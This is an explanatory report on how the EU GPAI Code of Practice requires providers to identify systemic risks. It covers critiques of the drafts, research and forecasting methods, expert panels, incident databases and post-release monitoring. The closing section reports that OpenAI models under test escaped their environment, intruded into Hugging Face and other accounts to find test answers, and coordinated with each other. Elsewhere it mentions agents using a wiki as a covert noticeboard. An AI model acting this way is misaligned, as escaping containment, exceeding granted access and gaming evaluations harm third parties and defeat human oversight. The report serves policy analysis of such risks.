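Civil society groups objected most strongly to the consequences of a provider leaving a risk out. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) explains that if a company did not select discrimination as a risk, it would not have to define an unacceptable level of it or plan for withholding a model that reached that level. Outside assessors would examine only the risks that the company had selected, and nobody would have to ask them whether the selection was complete. Independent review would therefore be weakest for risks that a provider wanted to hide or had failed to look for.

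*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) addressed a similar argument to Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission. Its signatories were organisations and academics, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online. They argued that the third draft had replaced the investigation and discovery of risks with optional selection. They also expected this to harm firms that build on these models, because a provider could decline to share information about a risk it had never selected.

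CDT then examined the laws that were supposed to fill the gap, and found holes in each:

- The AI Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply only to certain uses. Even then, the maker of a high-risk product need only manage risks that it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by giving users technical information, and it may be unable to change the underlying model.
- Whether the GDPR applies to a trained model depends on a case-by-case assessment of whether the model is anonymous.
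- The Digital Services Act requires assessments of fundamental-rights risks only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act covers designated "gatekeeper" companies and has no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights.

This is a strong reply to the chairs, because a developer that only supplies models to other businesses could avoid most of these duties. Some risks are also hard for anyone but the model's developer to address. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues note that the developer is often the only party able to inspect and clean the training data. Outside researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a large image dataset, only because the dataset was open to them.

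Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues used R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to illustrate the problem. R1 apparently fell below the Act's computation threshold, but the Commission could still have designated it as a model with systemic risk. They argued that, under the third draft, DeepSeek could have signed the Code without addressing the harmful bias that testers had already reported in R1.

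The legal arguments are more mixed. CDT relied on recital 110, which mentions a model's reach as well as its capabilities. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the Act's lead negotiators took a similar view in their own public letter, saying that large-scale adoption alone could produce these risks. But the definition treats reach as one way for a risk to have a significant impact, and separately requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The letter is evidence of what the negotiators intended, but the text they agreed is narrower.

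Research on dialect gave CDT a better argument. Larger language models understood African American English better than smaller ones did, but could also become more prejudiced against its speakers. If so, some discrimination grows with capability and might meet even the chairs' narrow test. One line of research cannot establish this for every rights risk, but it is a good reason to require providers to investigate.

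CDT also identified an inconsistency. The serious incidents that providers must report include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A company could thus have to report a harm that it had never had to look for. (CDT was wrong on one detail, as it wrote that the draft omitted environmental risks altogether. They were on the secondary list.)

These criticisms came from overlapping groups. Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT Europe, which signed the joint letter, and Harris signed it too. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently, but their account of the gaps in other laws doesn't depend on that agreement.

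On balance, the Act's wording justified the chairs in not declaring discrimination a systemic risk of every frontier model. But it did not justify giving providers so much freedom to decide whether to examine discrimination, because no one can know whether a risk is specific to a model's capabilities without studying the model.

### Hugging Face's objection to the compulsory risks

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and many of its users are small or open-source developers. Its *EU AI Act* (2024) criticized the list for a different reason, arguing that the first draft concentrated on remote dangers and almost entirely missed the most likely one, unintended harm from businesses deploying immature AI on a huge scale. It compared this harm to the worldwide computer outage caused by a failure at the security company CrowdStrike.

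It criticized individual entries, arguing that "loss of control" had no clear definition or account of how harm would occur, that persuasion depended too much on context for anyone to measure it in a model alone, and that automated AI research was at most a factor in other risks. In their next draft, a week later, the chairs folded automated research into another category and explained that capabilities are not risks in themselves, which was consistent with the last criticism.

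Hugging Face proposed grouping risks by the way they arise, with research to match each group:

- Using AI inappropriately in critical settings, where errors in AI-written code might cause a global outage.
- Information security problems that come with scale, such as the exposure of personal data.
- A drastic increase in abuse, for example by hackers who use AI to search vast amounts of data for leaked passwords.

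Independent researchers would lead the work, while developers would supply information and apply the findings. Hugging Face suspected that the chairs had instead chosen risks that large developers already covered in their safety policies, to win those developers' agreement.

When the third draft appeared, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) argued that only cyber offence was concrete enough to measure and mitigate. For biological risks, it cited research that found no immediate danger from the models of the time. On harmful manipulation, it said developers could define both "harmful" and "manipulation" as they liked. It said loss of control seemed closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. It argued that a large company could produce loosely related test results for these three risks, but a small team that relied on shared, established methods had no way to show it had done enough.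 It suggested making all three optional, at least until the Code's first review two years later.

The chairs assumed that the rules would cover only a small number of companies, in which case few small developers would have faced this problem. Hugging Face doubted that assumption because small teams were increasingly building highly capable models. The third draft offered some relief by letting providers skip more elaborate tests if a simple but rigorous one conclusively ruled out a given level of risk. It also let small companies that could not meet the scientific quality standards agree on an alternative with the AI Office.

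Hugging Face was right that requiring providers to assess a risk without an accepted test favours companies with the resources to improvise one. Its case against examining the risks at all is weaker. Making a risk compulsory means that providers must investigate it, not that the danger has been established. Evidence about current models is also of little use for judging the next generation, and in the second draft the chairs had invoked the precautionary principle for risks where the science was still incomplete.

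Hugging Face and the rights groups shared some criticisms of the drafts. In 2024 CDT Europe, like Hugging Face, thought the list gave too much weight to speculative dangers, and *Civil society's urgent warning* complained that all but one of the company safety policies cited in support of the third draft neglected human rights and child sexual abuse material. But by March 2025, Hugging Face was asking for fewer compulsory risks, while the rights groups were asking for more.

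### The final text

The final Code kept the four mandatory risks. It did not restore discrimination to the list or add privacy, child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. Defenders of the short list therefore kept its core, along with the Act's condition that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities.

The rights groups won a new requirement that signatories search for possible risks to fundamental rights, among other interests, before deciding which risks are systemic. Torchio and Goodger write that signatories must systematically analyse risks such as major accidents, child sexual abuse material and harm to mental health, and document the process. The law firm BCLP notes that discriminatory bias remains among the model tendencies that can create a systemic risk.

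But the provider still makes the decision, and the rights groups did not get the outside check they wanted on what providers leave out.

The three risks that Hugging Face wanted to make optional are all still compulsory. But the required search for risks also covers accidents and harms from everyday use, which the company had accused the chairs of neglecting.

The final version of the Code still separates four risks that every signatory must address from those left to the provider's judgement. Torchio and Goodger overstated the change when they welcomed this version as one that no longer distinguishes between systemic risks.

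## The 2025 process: finding candidate risks in research, markets and forecasts

Measure 2.1 of the final Code requires signatories to compile a broad list of candidate risks in addition to the four compulsory ones. A provider can put a risk on this first list if it believes the risk might be real.

### Five types of risk and their examples

The list starts from the five interests in the Act's definition, which the Code turns into five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Appendix 1.1, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in its copy of the Code, adds examples that signatories "will draw upon":

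- large accidents, and failures of critical infrastructure or sectors
- harm to public mental health
- discrimination, loss of privacy, and limits on what people can say or find out
- damage to the environment, and to the welfare of animals and other non-humans
- threats to democracy and to economic security, and the concentration of power
- content that is false, illegal, hateful or violent, or that radicalises people, with sexual abuse material involving children and intimate images made or shared without consent as named cases.

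To follow the procedure, a provider must therefore consider privacy, though it may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. The Code doesn't assign the examples to types, and the types overlap. A power cut caused by faulty AI-written control software, for example, would endanger safety, public security and, in hospitals, public health, but the provider needs to list it only once.

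This open search matters most for fundamental rights. Hacker and colleagues point out that the four compulsory risks barely cover these rights, except to a limited extent under harmful manipulation. A provider will therefore list most risks to privacy or equal treatment only if this search finds them.

### What counts as model-independent information

Providers must take into account several kinds of information, including "model-independent information", meaning data and research that are not tied to a specific model but can inform the assessment of several. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) counts user feedback as an example, but the Code treats end-user feedback as part of monitoring a provider's own model.

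Measure 3.1 lists eight methods for gathering this information: web searches, literature reviews, market analyses, reviews of training data, analysis of past incidents, forecasts of general trends, expert interviews or panels, and research with members of the public. The list begins with "such as", so no single method is compulsory.

Providers may also describe their methods very briefly in public. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It lists "model-independent information" under risk enumeration but names no method for obtaining it. The August version gave some of the Appendix 1.1 examples, such as economic security and concentration of power, but the November version left them out. A company that adopted the template's wording could still search thoroughly, but readers of its framework couldn't tell whether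 it had.

### Searches, markets and training data

Web searches are the quickest way to find uses that nobody has studied yet. The Code mentions open-source intelligence, which means gathering and piecing together evidence from public material. A search of online forums might turn up people trading ways to remove a model's guardrails, or a service that sells fake intimate images. The provider can write most of an entry from the seller, the technique and the victims. But the amount of online discussion is a poor guide to how serious a risk is, because a single rumour can be repeated on hundreds of pages and skilled attackers seldom advertise.

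Literature reviews supply risks that someone has argued for at length, and published taxonomies list hundreds. A category from a taxonomy becomes a useful entry only once the provider describes how its model could lead to the harm. What a review finds also depends on who conducts it. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) compiled the safeguards in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* through a narrative review, which relied on their "expertise and subjective judgement" instead of fixed search rules. Fifteen workshop participants rated an early list of 37 measures, and 76 experts later rated a final list of 27. Both groups mainly judged what was already listed, so a measure the team had overlooked could easily stay overlooked, and a review of risks can miss entries in the same way.

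A provider can use market analysis to learn what rival models can already do. If a competitor's model has begun to operate software unsupervised for days, a provider planning a similar feature can list the failures that might follow. The provider may also learn from market shares that many businesses depend on one supplier, and could then add a candidate risk related to economic security or concentration of power.

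Rankings of rival models need more care. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a public dashboard that compares models on four categories of systemic risk and lets users trace each rating to its benchmarks. Users choose how much a model's capability counts towards its score and whether to view average or worst-case results. Changing the weight on capability can substantially reorder the models, so a provider could pick the setting that makes its own model look good and see little reason to investigate further. The dashboard also covers only those four categories, which makes it more useful for comparing known risks than for finding new ones.

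Reviews of training data are an odd fit for "model-independent" information, although developers often use the same data for several models. The Code gives the example of searching for signs of poisoning or tampering, in which someone plants material that teaches a model harmful or hidden behaviour. A review might also find private medical records, or very little text in some European languages. These findings are possible causes of harm, and the provider has to work out what the harm could be, such as a model revealing a patient's diagnosis. A review that finds no problems is weak evidence that a model is safe, because the model can combine harmless facts into dangerous instructions.

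A provider can inspect its own data but often knows little about its competitors' data. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent formal requests in August 2026 to more than 30 AI companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

### Trend forecasts and the precautionary recital

The Code suggests forecasting algorithmic efficiency, computing power, data availability, and energy use. If the computation needed for a capability is falling quickly, many more groups may soon be able to build it, and the provider should include a wider range of actors in its entries. A forecast of energy use can lead directly to an entry on the environment.

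Recital (g) in the Code's official PDF (the seventh recital in the Future of Life Institute's copy) gives such forecasts extra weight. It invokes the precautionary principle, particularly for systemic risks where scientific data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment. When identifying risks, signatories should therefore take into account the "extrapolation of current adoption rates and research and development trajectories of models".

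Suppose 5 million people use a model for emotional support and the number doubles every six months. After two years there would be 80 million users, and the provider should consider the risk to public mental health across the EU with that figure in mind, even if 5 million users may seem too few to affect it. The recital does not determine whether the risk is systemic, but it makes the fact that a harm hasn't happened yet a weak reason for leaving a risk off the first list.

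Extrapolation goes wrong when a trend slows, as user growth eventually must, or suddenly speeds up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Most participants thought AI would not match a leading team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

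The error mattered because a provider that trusted the forecast dates could have put off considering a risk that the experts expected to grow fivefold. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that level.

Forecasts can also affect what they predict. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) warns that superforecasting, which relies on people with strong records of accurate prediction, may become a self-fulfilling prophecy. A company that expects its rivals to reach a capability next year may hurry to get there first.

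At the third meeting of the Code's Signatory Taskforce, participants discussed combining companies' forecasts into an industry-wide view of when models might reach riskier levels of capability (CADE, *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*). Pooling would add information because developers know their own plans better than outsiders do, but it would not remove any bias they all share.

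### How an expert panel works

An interview with one specialist can uncover a pathway that no document describes. A panel checks that specialist's opinion against those of other experts, but in an open meeting people may defer to the most senior member. The Delphi method reduces this problem because nobody on the panel knows who gave which answer.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the full procedure behind the survey of 272 experts discussed earlier. The survey had rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Apart from a question about overall concerns, experts answered only about risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each risk.

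For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Someone who allotted 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points would be giving a 15% chance of catastrophe. If the levels count as 1 to 5, that person's expected severity is:

(0.10 × 1) + (0.20 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.25 × 4) + (0.15 × 5) = 3.15

Experts did this twice, once assuming business as usual and once assuming that organisations and governments would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Before each later round, they saw histograms of the panel's answers and their colleagues' anonymous reasons, and could revise their own answers. The researchers then averaged the distributions.

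| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

The intervals indicate how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the average is from the truth.

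Means are also sensitive to extreme answers. If nine experts say 2% and a tenth says 80%, the mean is 9.8% but the median is 2%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so using medians might have put fewer risks above 10%.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes the median of experts' estimates to limit the effect of outliers. It follows the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi process short for "investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate". Each expert studies a detailed model of one risk and privately estimates every number in it, giving written reasons. The group then discusses its disagreements, and each expert estimates again, without having to agree with the others or change their mind. To reduce overconfidence, experts answer in four steps: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and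 how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. Some other protocols weight experts by performance, a practice that *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces to work published in 1991.

When a provider is still looking for risks, the written reasons are often more useful than the numbers because they describe how harm could occur. One participant in the Delphi study argued that power centralization persists because the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. The study also covered 14 sectors of the economy, and experts rated health care as highly vulnerable to overreliance on AI. A provider could develop that finding into an entry about doctors acting on a model's wrong advice.

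### How panels mislead

A panel that rates a fixed list can miss risks that aren't on it. Saeri and colleagues used the 24 risks in the MIT taxonomy and a scale with ten areas of harm. None of those areas was specifically about mental health, and none directly covered animals or AI systems, although Appendix 1.1 lists public mental health and non-human welfare as examples. AI welfare received low ratings, but the researchers warn against concluding that experts thought it unimportant, because the experts struggled to fit it into the scale.

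Rankings also depended on the question asked. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th for severity but 8th when everyone on the panel chose the three risks that concerned them most. A provider that kept only the ten most severe risks would have dropped this risk.

The probabilities may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

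*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares forecasts with the results of a randomised trial. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use language models from mid-2025. Beforehand, 77 forecasters predicted how many people in each group would complete all three core tasks.

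| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant, so the trial found no clear benefit from the models. The virologists made the least accurate forecasts despite knowing the most about the laboratory work, although only 17 of them took part. Much more capable models have appeared since, and the trial cannot show how much they would help.

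Biology experts expected models to pass a written test years later than they did, and to help beginners in the laboratory more than they did. Because the experts underestimated models in the first case and overestimated them in the second, a provider can't correct for these errors by adjusting every estimate up or down. Using an expert panel to add candidate risks is safer than removing a candidate because the panel gave it a low score.

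Suitable experts are also hard to find. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in its workshop noted that few people understand both AI development and a field such as biosecurity, and that these exercises are expensive. They questioned whether superforecasters could judge highly technical matters, such as how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack. The laboratory trial is some evidence that superforecasters can, but it was a single biology experiment.

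Using language models to simulate experts would be cheaper than consulting human ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared the two on a model of ransomware attacks. The human experts' estimates allowed for more extreme outcomes as AI capabilities moved beyond anything yet observed, but the simulated experts' estimates showed no such pattern. This is a serious drawback in a search for unprecedented risks, about which a panel ought to be least certain.

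### Asking the people affected

In the Delphi study, experts judged AI users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks. Few of these people would have qualified for the panel, which required relevant professional experience or a record of research. Of the panel's members, 79% came from Europe or North America.

The Code's last method helps to fill this gap through interviews, surveys and community consultations with lay people, including vulnerable groups. Teenagers might describe a companion chatbot that discourages them from seeing their friends. The provider could then list social isolation as a candidate risk, knowing who is harmed and roughly how. Respondents may not be typical, though, and they can be wrong about what caused a problem. They also can't report manipulation they didn't notice, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence of safety.

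### A circular reference between two measures

Under Measure 2.1, providers identify risks using information gathered under Measure 3.1. But Measure 3.1 is part of the analysis of risks that a provider has already identified, and it covers information "relevant to the systemic risk", gathered with a breadth and depth "appropriate for the systemic risk". Read literally, the two measures require a provider to know a risk before it can collect the information needed to identify it.

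The Code's glossary defines model-independent information as information that can inform systemic risk assessment, which expressly includes identification. On the first pass, "the systemic risk" can therefore reasonably mean any possible risk within the five types. The provider would search broadly under each type, then look more closely at whatever it finds.

Repeating the process can also reveal new risks. The parts of the analysis "may need to be implemented recursively", and if a provider finds its risks unacceptable, it must add safeguards and start again from identification. Suppose a broad search on public health turns up emotional dependence on chatbots, which the provider identifies as a systemic risk. It then interviews heavy users as part of the analysis, and several say a chatbot persuaded them to spend money they didn't have. The provider can add financial exploitation to its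 list in the next round. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that data on how people use a released model can also feed into later rounds.

This solves only part of the problem, because the deeper searches focus on risks the provider has already identified. If the provider left environmental risks out of the first search, interviews about emotional dependence are unlikely to reveal them. A provider that finds all its identified risks acceptable also has no immediate duty to restart the process, so a careless first search could go uncorrected until a change to the model requires a new assessment.

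### What an entry should contain

The Code sets no format for entries on the list. But the provider must next analyse characteristics of each risk, such as its source and how fast it could develop, which it can't do from a heading like "privacy" alone. A good entry gives the cause or actor, how the model could lead to the harm, the harm itself, the people affected and the evidence.

Gipiškis and colleagues mention a definition that suits this purpose, in which a risk is a possible unwanted event, as distinct from its source. The top item in the Delphi study, "dangerous capabilities", would make a poor entry under this definition because it names a source. It also overlaps with "weapons and cyberattacks".

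Here is how a provider might write up two of the Code's examples, neither of which is a compulsory risk:

| Part of the entry | Concentration of power | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Cause or actor | A few companies or governments that control the most capable models | Rapid growth in the use of the model and the data centres that run it |
| Pathway | AI replaces human labour and judgement, so strikes, consumer choice and votes restrain these organisations less | Data centres need more electricity, and suppliers meet the demand partly with fossil fuels |
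| Harm | Weaker democratic control and greater inequality | Pollution and pressure on resources |
| Those affected | Workers, voters and smaller businesses | People living near power stations, and the wider public |
| Evidence | An average estimate of an 18% chance of catastrophe within five years in the study by Saeri and colleagues; no historical base rate | An average estimate of 12% in the same study, even with mitigations; the provider's own energy forecasts |

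The evidence for both entries is mostly opinion, and the provider should record that. The provider can strengthen an entry by combining methods. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, for example, draws on historical case studies, expert judgements and reference-class forecasting, which starts from how often similar events have happened.

A heading that covers several pathways to harm needs an entry for each. For example, a doctor who acts on a model's wrong diagnosis and a patient who asks a chatbot instead of seeing a doctor are both relying too much on AI, but the harm happens in different ways, and assessing it requires different evidence.

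## The 2025 process: adding incidents, monitoring and regulators' warnings

Measure 2.1 requires a provider to consider incidents and near misses involving its own model and similar ones, in addition to research, markets and forecasts, which mostly concern what could go wrong. The provider must also consider what it learns from monitoring its model after release and relevant information from the AI Office and other official bodies.

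### Serious incidents and near misses

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
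- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's patient records and staff cancel operations for two days. The disruption is serious but may not be "irreversible", because the hospital recovers. The event might still qualify if a patient's health suffers.

The Code sets deadlines for a signatory's first report to the AI Office. It also names serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not mention.

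| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline after the signatory learns of that involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

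A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. Near misses should be more common than serious incidents, so they can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. But the Code does not require signatories to report them separately, so the AI Office receives near-miss data mainly in reports on serious incidents that seem connected to them. A near miss can also oblige a signatory to update its risk assessment, so a company that records near misses carefully may create more work for itself.

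The reports are confidential, so a provider learns about a competitor's incident mainly if the competitor, a victim or a journalist makes it public. Under the Code, signatories are to look for such cases in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases.

### Public incident databases

Two public collections of incidents are the usual starting points. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts reports from anyone, usually as news articles. Its editors group all the reports of an event under one incident number, and by the end of 2025 they had recorded more than 1,000 incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which uses software to find and group news articles. It has thousands of entries, including "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm, which overlap with near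 misses.

The two totals are not comparable because one depends on submissions and editors, while the other depends on automated news searches. Official reporting may not make the figures easier to compare. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that researchers had proposed reporting systems with different, even conflicting, designs and goals. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI. The European Commission has tried to align its separate reporting rules for high-risk AI systems with the OECD's work.

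To use an incident, a provider first codes it, which means recording its features in fixed categories. In the MIT taxonomy described earlier, the hospital case would have an AI system as its cause, an unintentional outcome and a date after deployment. Its domain would be system safety, failures and limitations. The provider then works out what could happen again, elsewhere or on a larger scale:

| Part of the entry | The incident | The candidate risk |
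|---|---|---|
| Cause or actor | An agent tidying one hospital's files | Agents that have permission to change important records |
| Pathway | The agent misreads an instruction and deletes records | Many organisations give agents built on the same model similar permissions |
| Harm | Two days of cancelled operations | Essential services stop in several places |
| Those affected | Patients at one hospital | Patients and the public across the EU |
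| Evidence | One newspaper report | The report, plus the provider's own data on unrequested deletions |

The last column goes well beyond the incident. The newspaper report shows that the failure is possible, but the claim that it could spread is based on what the provider knows about how customers use the model. If few customers let agents delete anything, the candidate is weak.

### What incident counts cannot show

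The number of reported incidents depends on three quantities:

reports = uses of AI × harmful incidents per use × share of incidents that someone reports

A public database supplies only the number of reports. Suppose reports of harmful medical advice from chatbots rise from 100 to 200 in a year. If people asked three times as many medical questions and the share of cases reported stayed the same, the rate of harm per question fell by a third. If journalists also became twice as likely to cover such cases, it fell by two thirds. But the doubling could also mean that chatbots gave harmful advice more often, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

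Press attention also affects which risks appear at all. Journalists are more likely to report on a chatbot that insults a celebrity than on one that gives slightly worse answers to thousands of job applicants, none of whom knows what the others received. Harms that build up slowly, such as concentration of power, may never produce an event with a date and an identifiable victim. These gaps matter for candidate lists because Uuk and colleagues found in their taxonomy that systemic risks tend to develop gradually.

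Some incidents stay hidden for months even when they leave many traces. According to four researchers cited in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for developers as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July 2026. The researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. The European Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, but declined to say when. A provider searching for incidents in July could easily have found nothing about this one.

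An empty record is especially weak evidence about rare catastrophes. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, and five years pass without one. The highest annual probability that is still consistent with this record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the value of *p* for which:

(1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.45

Five years without a catastrophe therefore cannot rule out an annual risk of 45%. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe from the worst risks at about 21% over five years, and the record so far can neither confirm nor refute that estimate. The calculation also overstates the strength of this evidence, because it assumes that the models of five years ago were as dangerous as today's.

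Incident data are therefore good grounds for adding a risk to the list and poor grounds for removing one.

### Monitoring a model after release

A provider can often see how much people use its model, so it can measure some of what public databases lack. Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to monitor a model from the day they place it on the market until they withdraw it. Suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware. Signatories can also analyse logs in ways that protect privacy, or inspect reasoning that the model does not show to users.

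Suppose a provider examines a random sample of 10 million conversations and finds signs of emotional dependence in 3,000, or 0.03%. If people hold 500 million conversations with the model each week, about 150,000 would show the same signs. This estimate counts conversations rather than people, and the signs may be unreliable. But the provider can compare the rate between months or model versions, and it could not get such a rate from news reports.

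Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of the model, to its reasoning if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories cannot normally delay publication of the evaluators' results by more than 30 business days. Outside access helps find risks the provider would prefer not to look for, though signatories can withhold it for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer".

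Monitoring has several blind spots:

- A new model has no record of public use, so its first assessment relies on data from earlier or similar models.
- Once people download an open model and run it on their own computers, the developer cannot see what they do with it.
- The Code expressly requires signatories to monitor a model within finished products only when they provide or deploy those products themselves. They may know little about a recruitment tool or a medical assistant that another company has built.
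- Measure 3.5, like the measure on model-independent information, describes monitoring in relation to a risk that the provider has already identified. A system that searches logs for signs of weapons development won't notice emotional dependence.

The AI Office discussed this measure at the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce on 17 July 2026. According to the German trade publication Digital Magazin, it explained that analysing how people use a model can form part of post-market monitoring, and that the results complement pre-release tests and can inform several steps of the risk assessment. The Code had required continuous assessment since 2025, although Digital Magazin presented the AI Office's explanation as a change from one-off testing to continuous observation. The AI Office did add confirmation that patterns of ordinary use count as evidence, even when nobody has reported harm.

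This makes it harder for a provider to justify ignoring its own usage data. According to Mondaq, the AI Office sent providers formal requests for information in August 2026 that covered monitoring after release.

### Information from regulators and scientists

Providers must also take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the AI Act's Scientific Panel, and other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The information counts whether these bodies publish it or send it to the provider.

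The Commission appointed the Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026, nearly eleven months after it published the Code, so this source of information did not exist until then. The members serve renewable two-year terms and include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, one of the chairs who drafted the Code.

The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert". Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the panel can send one to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority and must give reasons and relevant facts. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model or request measures from its provider. A third of the panel's members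 can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, though the AI Office may refuse.

An alert about one provider's model could be an important warning to other providers, since their models may have the same weakness. But the panel sends its alerts to the AI Office, so other providers can use an alert only if someone passes on or publishes its substance.

The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, records no alerts, but it does list a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring, and AI systems that improve themselves. The page gives no findings from the meeting, so providers learned from it which topics concerned the panel but little about the risks.

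The AI Office's public information has also been general. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published on 3 August, singled out risks to European cybersecurity and risks from AI acting outside human control, both of which were already on the compulsory list. The same notice announced confidential channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on general-purpose models. These channels may give the AI Office evidence that no provider has, but they will help with risk identification only if the Office shares what it learns.

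The position of international bodies is less clear. Under the Code, information from an initiative counts if the AI Office has endorsed it, and the only example given is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study advanced AI. This could mean that the AI Office has already endorsed the network, or only that the network is the kind of body it might endorse. The ambiguity makes little practical difference to a careful provider, which would find the network's published research in its literature review anyway.

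### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets, and it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. It had reported the breach to law enforcement but did not know which model had powered the agents.

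Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. During an internal test of hacking ability, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, the models had left an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. They had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gives a fuller account. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the activity, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Agents that should have worked separately found ways to exchange messages, divide up tasks and share discoveries. Some objected or refused to join in. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during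 the incident. The intrusion did not improve the agents' scores, and many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring system required more.

The case shows how much an incident's classification can depend on when someone makes it. On 16 July, the evidence suggested that an unknown attacker had used AI as a weapon, which the MIT taxonomy would place under malicious use. After 21 July, system safety was the better category, because no human had directed the attack. A provider that never updated its original record would have drawn the wrong lesson.

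Two of the candidates it supports, loss of control and cyber offence, were already compulsory, but it changes which scenarios a provider should write for them. For loss of control, the new scenario is a model that escapes during development while pursuing a narrow task, with no wider plan. The loss of control was partial, since OpenAI could still stop the test runs once it noticed the problem. Hugging Face had argued in March 2025 that loss of control seemed closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard, but its own experience has made that position much harder to defend.

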